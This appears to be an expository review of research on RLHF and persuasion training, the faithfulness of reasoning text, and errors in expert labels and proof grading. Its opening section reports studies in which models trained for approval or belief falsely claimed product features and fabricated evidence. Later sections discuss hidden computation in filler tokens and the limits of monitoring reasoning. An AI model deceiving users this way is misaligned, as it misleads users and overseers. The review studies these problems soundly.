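A model should learn correct answers more easily when it has enough information to work them out and the judge has enough to recognise them. A later reanalysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that Wen and colleagues' question task met neither condition. The reward model never saw the story behind the questions. The model in training saw only the opening of each story, and in 86–88% of cases this did not contain enough information to settle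 the question, so the model could do little except guess and defend its guess.

The ICLR Blogposts team then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. With the reward based on general preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance.

According to the reanalysis, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since busy human evaluators can't read everything. That is true of some evaluation, but they did not mention the restriction in their paper and presented the training as standard. The question task is therefore weak evidence about well-run RLHF. It is still good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when neither it nor the judge can tell which answer is right. The reanalysis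 found that the training setup had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but it did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation.

A model can also learn to mislead a judge who lacks information that the model has. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant trained for users' immediate satisfaction. Users could see a product's price but had to ask the assistant about its features. When the assistant's information showed that a product lacked the feature a user wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When its information did not cover the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model took to be true. Its claims to users matched those estimates less closely after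 training, so the model did not seem to have become confused about the products.

The problem should be worst when a model is rewarded for being believed, with no separate test of accuracy. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials and rewarded them for raising a juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When the juror was hard to persuade, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrications. The juror was another language model, so the study does not show how people would respond.

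How strongly such training affects human readers is less certain. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of a small model on 835 people. A version trained on persuasive texts became no more persuasive after further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments (d = 0.03, where 0.2 is usually considered small). The further training used a fixed set of arguments, so the model never received feedback on its own attempts.

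For each reply, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model generate at least 12 candidates and used the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. For openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy was much smaller than in the shopping and trial experiments, where training changed the model itself.

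Better rewards can reduce the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining guidance on honest persuasion with penalties for dishonest tactics, which they could detect because each case had a fixed list of evidence. Other researchers train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Approval alone doesn't show whether any of these methods has worked, so developers also need to give reviewers outputs known to be wrong and compare how many pass before and after training.

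## Whether the steps that make sense to people are the ones the model uses

To learn which written steps a model relied on, researchers have to alter the text and see what changes. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy and colleagues deleted sentences from models' reasoning one at a time, recorded which deletions changed a later sentence, and asked people to predict the results. People did little better than chance, partly because the sentences that mattered by this test sometimes contained nothing about the problem.

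### Predicting the effect of a deletion

The researchers had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, write reasoning for 15 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Both models answered every problem correctly.

Suppose the researchers want to know whether the fourth sentence of a text influenced the tenth. They delete the fourth, keep the other eight before the tenth, and let the model write the next sentence. They run the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, so any difference from the original tenth sentence must come from the deletion. Another language model then scores how close the old and new sentences are in meaning, on a ten-point scale. A score of 2 or less means the deleted sentence influenced the tenth, and a score of 8 or more means it did not. The researchers discarded cases with scores in between. They checked a sample of 200 sentences by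 hand and found no mistakes in the scoring.

They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would only write it again. The test therefore doesn't cover the first place a reader might look.

For each of 50 questions, participants saw the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to choose the only one of the four that was influential. As a hint, they also saw how the model's new sentence would begin without the influential one. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the half who performed better earned a bonus.

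Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or engineering, people with master's degrees and people who used AI more often did no better than others. Participants spent a median of 44 seconds on each question, but taking longer did not improve their answers.

Majority votes were not much more accurate. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. The body of the paper gives the accuracy of these choices as 40%, while the abstract gives 42%. The 40% figure is probably right, because it equals 10 correct answers out of 25, and no whole number of correct answers gives 42%.

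Participants also scored very differently on the two models, with 37.8% on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on text from Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, so something in those questions drew people towards the wrong sentences. All 80 people answered the same 50 questions, which came from only 30 texts, so another set of questions could give a noticeably different overall average.

### What the test counts as influence

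The sprint problem described earlier is one of the 50 questions. One of its four options restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and many readers would choose it as the source of "Each sprint is 60 meters," but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

The restatement fails the test because the question also gives the length of a sprint. Deleting one copy of a fact has little effect when another copy remains, even if the model was using the deleted copy. Any test that deletes one sentence at a time has this weakness, and reasoning text is very repetitive.

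The replacement sentence, "So first, maybe I should find", is no evidence that the model can no longer recall how long a sprint is. The model wrote something else at this point and may well state the length a sentence later. The test detected a change in the order or direction of the text, which need not mean a change in what the model treats as true.

Other questions printed in the paper show the same thing:

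- In a problem about buying glasses, the model works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" If the researchers delete "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier, it goes straight to "Therefore, the total cost should be". Most participants chose the sentence that works out the discounted price.
- In a problem about a download, the influential sentence is "First, let me break down the problem into parts." Without it, the model writes "Let me break it down step by step", which more or less puts the missing sentence back.
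- In a problem about a dance class, the target is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." The replacement begins "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", which is the same calculation by another method.

The dance class problem also provides a clear case of dependence on content. When the researchers delete the sentence that works out that 16 students remain, the model next produces a question about what "remaining" refers to, instead of calculating 25% of 16. Most participants got this one right. The paper prints eight questions on which participants largely agreed, four that most of them got right and four that most got wrong. The influential sentence contains quantities from the problem in all four that most got right, and is a stock phrase in two of the four that most got wrong. These eight selected questions suggest that people do better when a sentence matters because of its content, but they are too few to establish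 it.

Temperature 0 makes small influences look large. Suppose that with the full text, the model gives "Each" a 36% chance of being the next word and "So" 35%. If a deletion only swaps these two figures, the model will switch from "Each" to "So", and the rest of the sentence will follow from the new first word. The test records a complete change of meaning, as it would if the chance of "Each" had dropped from 90% to zero. Measures that sample many continuations can distinguish these cases.

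The study shows that people cannot predict which deletions will redirect the text, at least for these two models on easy problems. That matters to anyone who reads reasoning text to learn why a model stopped to check its work or changed its approach. The study does not show that people are wrong about where the model got its numbers. It also does not show which sentences the final answer depended on, because the researchers regenerated only the target sentence.

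### Reasoning text as stored state

*State over Tokens*, the later paper with the Catalan numbers, offers a general account of why "Okay, let's see" would affect whether a model checks its answer 17 sentences later. Levy and colleagues describe the text as stored state. A log records what a program has done, but a state only has to contain what the program needs to continue. Different computations can leave the same state, so a reader can't work backwards from the state to the computation.

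The paper warns against two assumptions. The first is that the text includes every step of the computation. A program could compute the Catalan numbers two at a time and print only the second of each pair, so its output would be 1, 5, 42, without the 2 and the 14. The second assumption is that the model uses words with their ordinary meanings. When a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the sentence might work as a signal for something unrelated to reconsidering.

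This account is compatible with the deletion results, but it would be compatible with almost any others, because it allows a stock phrase to matter a great deal or not at all. It also allows text to be both state and description. In the triangle problem, the model needs the hypotenuse of 13 cm for the final sum, and the line that stores this number also means what it appears to mean. The paper leaves open whether language can serve as both in general.

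Reasoning text that leaves out some of the model's working can still be accurate about the rest. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of what researchers have reported as unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

### Training on text that readers dislike

Researchers can also test whether readable steps are the useful ones by training models on them. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about overlapping dates. In one question, a man works at a university from 1965 to 1966, and the model must find his other employer at the time, a museum where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

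Each model trained on one of four kinds of reasoning text, always followed by the correct answer:

- DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning
- a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation of it by GPT-4o-mini
- a short template that names the relation between the dates and quotes the relevant fact

R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, all except Qwen3-8B. The template gave the lowest accuracy. The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the texts, with 25 assigned to each kind and five examples per person. The raters scored the template higher than R1's reasoning, at about 4.8 out of 5 against 3.4, averaged across six questions about how clear, predictable and complete the reasoning was. They also found R1's reasoning far more demanding to read (4.65, against 2.31 for the template).

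Length could explain both results. The template runs to about 45 tokens, while R1 tends to write at length even on simple problems. Long texts tire readers, but a model that learns to write more before answering gets more computation. The study did not separate length from clarity, which would have required long texts that were easy to follow and short texts that were hard to follow. The raters also judged only how well they could follow the text, not which steps a model had used. The study therefore shows that the training text people find easiest to follow need not be the most useful, but it does not show that models ignore the steps people find sensible. R1's reasoning scored 3.4, which is above the middle of the scale, so readers did not find it incomprehensible.

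In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same three researchers tested the effect of training models on false reasoning. They filled in the template with the wrong relation and the wrong fact, but kept the correct answer. Models trained on false templates scored higher than those trained on correct ones in three of seven combinations of model and dataset, and lower in the other four. On the date questions, a small Qwen model scored 63.9% after training on false templates and 52.9% after training on correct ones, whereas an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 79.3% and 82.0%, respectively.

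Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct reasoning text does not reliably lead to correct answers. But in five of the seven combinations, training on answers alone beat training on correct templates. The models evidently had little need for the text on these tasks, so it's not surprising that its content made little difference. A better test would use a task on which the text clearly helps.

### Reasoning that belongs to another problem

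Mazes provide such a task. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. For the reasoning text, they used records of a standard search algorithm called A*. The algorithm keeps a list of cells that it could explore next and gives each cell n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal. The algorithm explores the cell with the lowest score, adds its free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Every operation becomes one line of the record. A program can replay the record and reject it at the first illegal line, such as a move into a wall, so nobody has to judge whether the reasoning looks right.

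The researchers trained some models on paths alone, some on correct records followed by paths, and some on swapped records, in which a real A* search of a different maze is followed by the correct path for the maze in question. They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a language model that already had its general training, using records written in English. All of these models trained on mazes without loops. The table shows the share of mazes each model solved.

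| Model and test mazes | Paths alone | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small model, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Small model, open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, same kind as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

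The small model gained as much from training on swapped records as on correct ones. After training on swapped records, every record it wrote was invalid. It wrote out a search of some other maze and then gave the right path through the actual one. In a second pair of small models, trained on more open mazes, the one trained on swapped records did much better than the one trained on correct records (89.1% against 56.2%), and a repeat with different starting weights gave a similar result.

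When the researchers swapped only some of the records, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the proportion of swapped records rose. They take this to mean that consistent format matters more to such models than correct content. They also suggest that the text may work like an addition to the prompt, making the right answer more likely whether or not anyone can read it.

These results show that a model can benefit from text whose meaning is unrelated to the problem, but not that a model ignores the meaning of valid text. On familiar mazes, when the small model trained on correct records found a correct path, its record was valid 97.7% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues stress that this is below 100%, but the shortfall is small for a check that rejects a whole record over one bad line. A model that relies on its record would also repeat the record's mistakes, which may be one reason the models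 with swapped records sometimes did better.

The link between valid records and correct paths was weaker in other conditions. When mazes needed longer searches than any in the training data, the share of correct paths with a valid record fell to 62%, and to 52% for the longest searches. Further training by reinforcement learning also weakened the link for one of two models. The accuracy of the model trained on open mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%. Rewarding correct answers evidently does not guarantee that a model's reasoning stays valid, even when it was mostly valid to begin with.

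Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with the others, since swapped records raised accuracy far above the 1.3% the model scored without maze training. But training on paths alone raised it slightly more. Compared with path-only training, swapped records did not help on familiar mazes or long corridors, while correct records added 21 points on the corridors. Correct records beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen may have seen mazes in its earlier training. Still, it was the only general language model they trained on mazes, and it did better with reasoning that made sense, which is a reason for caution about extending the small-model results to such systems. The same research group goes much further in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), arguing against calling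 the text "thinking" at all.

### Computation behind meaningless tokens

Irrelevant text may help because each extra token lets the model do more computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed this in a simple case by replacing reasoning text with rows of dots. They trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to zero in each position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 75, 22 and 13 pass because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

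A list of 12 items has 220 possible triples. The model got 66% of the lists right without intermediate tokens, which was close to chance on this data, and 100% with dots. At each dot, the model can look back at the list and add up one pair of items. Its next layer can check whether a third item completes the sum, and the position that produces the answer can collect the results, without any of these steps appearing in the printed text.

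The model learned the method only when its training data also contained written solutions that split the problem into separate pairs. Training on dots alone gave no benefit, and neither did training on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results.

Dots let a model do more calculations side by side, but not a longer sequence of them, because every dot passes through the same fixed number of layers. In the triangle problem, the model must find the sum of the squares before it can take the square root, and it needs the root to add up the perimeter. It may be able to complete a sequence this short in one pass, but for a long enough sequence it has to write out intermediate results.

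In 2024, the commercial models that researchers had tested, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from such filler. Newer general-purpose models gain a little without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on sums of two recalled facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and that counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as expected, since a model cannot start on a problem it has not yet read. The DeepSeek V3 gain may be fragile, as a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported finding no significant improvement in that model.

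### When the model needs the text

If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, the text it writes can be irrelevant without making the answer worse. The text should be more informative on tasks the model could not do without writing, such as those with many steps that depend on earlier ones.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR suggests treating the reasoning text as a scratchpad for tasks that demand memory or planning, rather than as a narrative of the model's reasoning. The text can then leave out many things and still contain what a developer needs to monitor the model, and METR's experiments suggest that it might. In a later post, METR (2025) describes a Google DeepMind study that found reasoning text is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

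Whether a model needs its reasoning text depends on the model as well as the task. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines an earlier measure of how much a model's answers depend on that text. Within one family of models, dependence was highest at 13 billion parameters and lower in both smaller and larger models. This is likely because the smallest models could not make good use of the text and the largest could often do without it. A low score may therefore mean only that the questions were too easy for the model.

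This affects how much we can conclude from the other results. Educated adults and both models could easily solve the problems in the deletion study. In most of the tests with false templates, models did better with no reasoning. The small maze models are the exception, because they clearly needed some text and yet managed with the wrong text. But they may have used that text mainly as room to compute, like the dots. Text that a model needs is therefore more likely to be informative, but this isn't guaranteed. The argument is strongest when the steps have to happen one after another and the model has had no training that would teach it a private code.

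The text a model uses in its reasoning does not have to be easy for people to read. A model could store a result it needs in an abbreviation or in another language, and a reader who skipped that line would miss a step the model relied on.

### Small models and frontier systems

Most of the evidence that reasoning text doesn't mean what it appears to mean comes from models that researchers trained for the purpose, ranging from 34 million to 8 billion parameters. Researchers can control the training data and check every step in these models, but the results show only what can happen in a model of this general design, not how often it happens in the systems people use. The deletion study used two full-scale reasoning models without modifying them, so it is more relevant to real use, though both models date from 2025.

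There is less direct evidence on frontier systems. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning. Adding filler, such as a row of numbers, raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. So at least one frontier model of late 2025 could use meaningless tokens for relevant computation without training on filler dots. The test did not measure how much of this computation happens while a model writes ordinary reasoning.

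Researchers disagree about what to expect from the newest models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic said he doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said his company's model reasons as a human would, and pointed to the reasoning OpenAI released with its 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Everyone the magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not always apply to the latest systems.

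Outside researchers have little chance of finding out which steps a model used. OpenAI has not published its models' raw reasoning since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI released the unit distance proof with a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A reader can check the mathematics in such a summary, but to test which steps the model used, a researcher would need the original reasoning and a way to make the model continue from an altered version of it.

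## Errors in human-written solutions and expert labels

Researchers usually judge whether a model's step is valid by comparing it with a human-written solution or with a label from an expert who has read the step. These solutions and labels sometimes contain errors, so when a model's step conflicts with one, either could be wrong, and finding out which requires a separate check.

### An audit of human proofs

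Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, ran such a check on P-FOLIO, a set of short logic problems with step-by-step solutions written by people. For every step, the writer recorded which premises or earlier steps it rests on. P-FOLIO includes formal-logic versions of the premises and conclusions but not of the steps, so Ansari and Liza had a language model translate the steps. They then used a program to test whether each step follows logically from the premises it cites.

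Ansari and Liza used a program to test 386 human-written solutions, and 202 (52.3%) passed every check. Most of the failures had causes other than a wrong proof. The program tested 1,305 steps and found 230 that did not follow from the premises the writer had cited, but 191 of those passed when Ansari and Liza tested them again using all the premises in the problem.

In one problem, the first premise is that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and the second is that he was a member of both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The human solution correctly concludes that some German politician was a member of both, but it cites only the second premise when the conclusion needs both.

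Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 steps by hand.

| Source of the failure | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human reasoning | 21 | A premise denies that a song is all of the following: classical, something Max listens to, and from the 12th century. The writer infers that it is not from the 12th century. |
| Translation of the step | 11 | The premises treat "Wildfeed" as a category of programme, but the translation treats it as the name of one programme. |
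| Formal version of the premises | 7 | A premise describes Bob as a businessman, but its formal version has him only as a business person. |

The 21 human errors are 1.6% of the steps tested. Even if each were in a different solution, they would affect only 5.4% of the 386 solutions. The pass rate is much lower for whole solutions than for single steps because one failed step fails the whole solution, and solutions average about four steps. If 18% of steps fail for any reason, and the failures are spread at random, about half of all four-step solutions will contain at least one failed step. Some solutions also failed because they referred to an earlier step that was missing from the released data.

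The true rate of human error is probably somewhat higher than 1.6%. A writer can reason badly and still reach a claim that the premises support, and such a step would be among the 191. Another 209 steps were not tested, mostly because the available formal vocabulary could not express them. Some steps may also have passed because they were translated badly. Ansari and Liza checked 50 of the steps that passed and found that 46 were translated faithfully.

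Whether an incomplete citation counts as an error depends on what the answer key is for. The omission doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true, but it matters a great deal if the key is meant to teach a model to justify each step, or if a model loses marks for citing a premise that the human writer forgot.

The formal premises were less reliable than the human reasoning. Before testing any steps, Ansari and Liza checked 763 problems that had a definite answer and readable formal premises. In 354 (46%), the formal premises did not imply the dataset's answer. About six in ten of these had a recognisable fault, such as two spellings of the same name. Ansari and Liza excluded all 354, so their results apply only to the better-prepared part of the dataset.

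### How reliable expert step labels are

Most evaluations of step-checking models rely on labels instead of complete human solutions. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of the main sets, contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the first error in each solution, or marked the solution as having none. They did not label later steps because it is unclear how to judge a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake, like the perimeter of 31 cm in the triangle problem.

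The annotators found the work difficult. They hesitated so much when unsure how to solve a problem that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three of the five annotators agreed. The table shows how often the first three agreed on the remaining solutions.

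| Source of problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of all the remaining solutions. They had not agreed on the discarded ones, so they agreed on about 46% of everything they read. Agreement requires three people to choose the same step from a solution that often has eight or nine, and two of them may see the same flaw but place it one step apart, so the 46% figure does not mean that experts are wrong half the time.

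Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it removes the cases that experts find hardest. A model that scores 80% on ProcessBench might do worse on unfiltered solutions. The earlier finding that 51.8% of correct answers on Omni-MATH came from invalid reasoning also comes from these filtered labels.

*LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers science and logic problems, required only two of three annotators to agree on the first error. Most or all of the annotators had bachelor's degrees. Depending on the subject, 8% to 28% of the labels were decided by two votes to one. The discard rate was about 15%, half that of ProcessBench, but the looser agreement rule could account for the difference.

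Much less is known about errors in PRM800K, although developers have trained many process reward models on it. Lightman and colleagues screened their labellers and mixed in solutions with known labels to check quality. *VersaPRM* (2025) puts the dataset's accuracy at around 80%, but cites only a GitHub discussion. The estimate also seems to refer to whole solutions. PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution, so if errors were independent, 98% accuracy on single steps would mean that about 80% of solutions had every label right. If the 80% referred to single steps instead, the labels would be far less reliable.

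Automatic labels are not clearly worse. The same paper used a language model to label reasoning in 14 subjects, and its authors checked a sample by hand. They agreed with 83% of the labels on texts the model had marked as correct and 70% on those it had marked as flawed. The model had been given the correct answer and a definition of each label, and without them, agreement on the texts it marked as correct fell to 7%.

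Some questions produce poor agreement whoever answers them. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared two models' labels for the steps of a system that searches for documents before answering. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the models had to decide whether the text added useful new information. Reasoning steps were only a tenth of the sample, so the 0.12 is uncertain. The instructions for PRM800K also asked whether a step made progress, and labellers may have disagreed about that even when they agreed that the step was correct.

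### How far experts agree about whole proofs

The Open Proof Corpus (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 5,062 model-written proofs, mostly for high-school competition problems, each with a human verdict. Its 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of these.

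Some of that agreement would happen by chance. About 43% of the proofs in the collection are correct, so two judges who guessed at random in those proportions would agree 51% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.8, which is high for such a difficult task.

Dekoninck and colleagues also estimated how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each has an error rate of p and their errors are independent,

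0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

and p is about 5%. The assumption of independence matters here. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error that one expert overlooks is probably easy for another to overlook as well. If both judges were wrong on 3% of proofs, the same 90.4% agreement would imply that each was wrong on nearly 8%.

Misses seem to be the more common kind of mistake in other expert labelling too. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples separately and then discussed their disagreements. In 69.3% of the labels they changed, an expert had missed a contradiction.

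Judges may also disagree because they have different standards. *QEDBench* (2026), a set of university-level proofs, has two marking schemes, one that follows an undergraduate course and its textbook definitions and another that lets a proof skip any step a specialist would find trivial. The same proof could pass under one scheme and fail under the other without either grader making a mistake. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues wrote detailed rules about acceptable omissions, which probably raised agreement.

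Research mathematics is harder to grade. In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems problems that the mathematicians have solved but not yet published. The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and according to Harvard, the organisers found some of the AI solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that was good enough to pass with minor revisions at most.

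The final ratings combine the referees' views, so they do not show how often referees disagreed. But the referees' comments help explain why grading was hard. The AI solutions often covered routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the most difficult step, sometimes calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain the result. These are omissions, the type of error that crowd workers in the moral study noticed least often. One expert refereed each human solution before the test, and the mathematicians revised some as a result.

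*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the changes for the third batch, released in October 2026. Thirty experts scored correctness separately from exposition and the crediting of earlier work. A wrong proof could score below zero for correctness, which is less than a blank page would get. Separate scores should make it harder for good writing to raise the mark for a faulty argument, and the penalty accounts for the time an expert loses on a convincing but wrong proof.

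Proofs by professional mathematicians contain errors too. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. The researchers chose the papers for their known errors, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are.

### What a faulty key does to a score

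Suppose 10% of the labels in a key are wrong. A perfect judge will disagree with the key on those labels and score 90%, while a judge that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will score 100%.

A judge can also beat the perfect one by sharing only some of the annotators' mistakes. When there are only two possible labels,

measured score = 1 − j − k + 2b

where j is the share of items the judge gets wrong, k is the share the key gets wrong, and b is the share they both get wrong. If a judge is wrong on 8 items in 100, and the key is also wrong on 6 of those, the judge scores 1 − 0.08 − 0.10 + 0.12 = 94%. That is four points more than a judge that is never wrong.

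An error rate of 10% is realistic, at least for automatic labels. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and had to correct 46 of them (10.2%). The labels were based on how often a model went on to succeed from each step.

In the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found that a majority vote of five GPT-5 attempts matched the human verdict on 90.8% of test proofs, slightly above the 90.4% agreement between pairs of human judges. Both figures measure agreement with a human who is sometimes wrong. If that human is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect judge would score only 95%. GPT-5's true accuracy would also be about 95% if its mistakes are unrelated to the human ones, the same as the estimate for a single human judge. With 292 test proofs, a difference of less than half a point is too small to show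 whether GPT-5 or people judge better.

Label errors distort scores much more when invalid steps are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are invalid, and annotators miss 10 of them and wrongly reject 19 of the 950 valid steps. About 97% of their labels are correct, but 19 of the 59 steps they labelled invalid are valid. A perfect judge would be scored as finding only 40 of 59 errors (68%), and 10 of the 50 steps it rejected would count as false alarms.

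Keys that list only some of the errors cause a similar problem. Barkallah and colleagues count a reported error as false if it does not match one that the checked paper's authors disclosed. They note that the resulting false-alarm rate is an upper bound, since a checker may have found a real mistake that nobody has yet corrected.

Process reward models are trained on labels as well as tested on them. Random errors should partly cancel out over a large training set, but a model can learn a consistent bias. If labellers tend to reject valid steps that are hard to verify, a model trained on their labels will probably reject such steps too, and a test labelled by the same people will count those rejections as correct. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model on the verdicts of their 13 judges and raised its score from 71.3% to 88.1% on proofs graded by the same group. The improvement was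 smaller on other data but remained, so the model had learned more than the judges' habits.

The results for PRM800K are also encouraging. Zheng and colleagues found that a model trained on its labels did better on ProcessBench than the existing process reward models they tested, several of which were trained on automatic labels. Different people labelled the two datasets, so the personal habits of the ProcessBench annotators can't explain the model's better results, though mistakes that both groups tend to make could still have raised its score.

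Researchers often try to clean a key by having experts recheck the items on which a strong model disagrees with it. This takes little expert time, but it misses the errors that the model and the key share. In the example of the judge that scored 94%, experts would recheck six items and find four errors in the key and two by the judge. The judge would then score 98%, although the corrected key would still contain the six errors it shares with the judge. To find such errors, the experts would also have to recheck a random sample of the items on which the judge and the key agree.

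## What happens when non-specialists judge specialist work

Annotators who label a model's steps can usually solve the problem or at least follow a reference solution, but many people who read a model's reasoning on a hard problem can do neither. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied people in this position by asking them to judge proofs, explanations, abstracts and lectures in fields they don't know well.

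### Undergraduates checking proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates at the start of a course on writing proofs. Each student read four arguments for the claim that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Earlier students had written all four for a take-home test, and only one was a proof.

One of the other three arguments starts with n² being a multiple of 3 and then sets n = 3m, which assumes what it has to prove. The algebra that follows, n² = (3m)² = 3(3m²), is correct, but it shows only that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². On first reading, two of the eight students rejected this argument, four accepted it and two were unsure. One student who still accepted it at the end wrote that it was "the easiest for me to understand".

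Across all four arguments, 15 of the 32 first judgements were right, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". Selden and Selden describe this as about what chance would produce. Of the 23 definite judgements, 65% were right, and someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten.

By the end of the interviews, which lasted about an hour, 26 of the 32 judgements (81%) were right. The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked questions and encouraged the students to keep thinking, but never told them which arguments were proofs. Some of the improvement came because students could no longer answer "unsure". But their definite answers also became more accurate, so careful questioning seems to have helped.

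The students mostly read line by line and noticed local mistakes, such as one letter standing for two different numbers. They rarely asked whether the argument as a whole proved the right claim. When asked how they read proofs, they described a thorough procedure, but they evidently could not carry it out reliably. Many judged an argument by whether it gave them a feeling of understanding. Selden and Selden suspect that this feeling is useful to mathematicians, who have learned to connect it with correctness, but misleads students.

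A later study, Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, supports part of that suspicion. In it, 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians judged the same four arguments and two others. Three of the six contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians always rejected these three, although they disagreed about the others. The students accepted the flawed arguments in 28 of 54 cases (52%).

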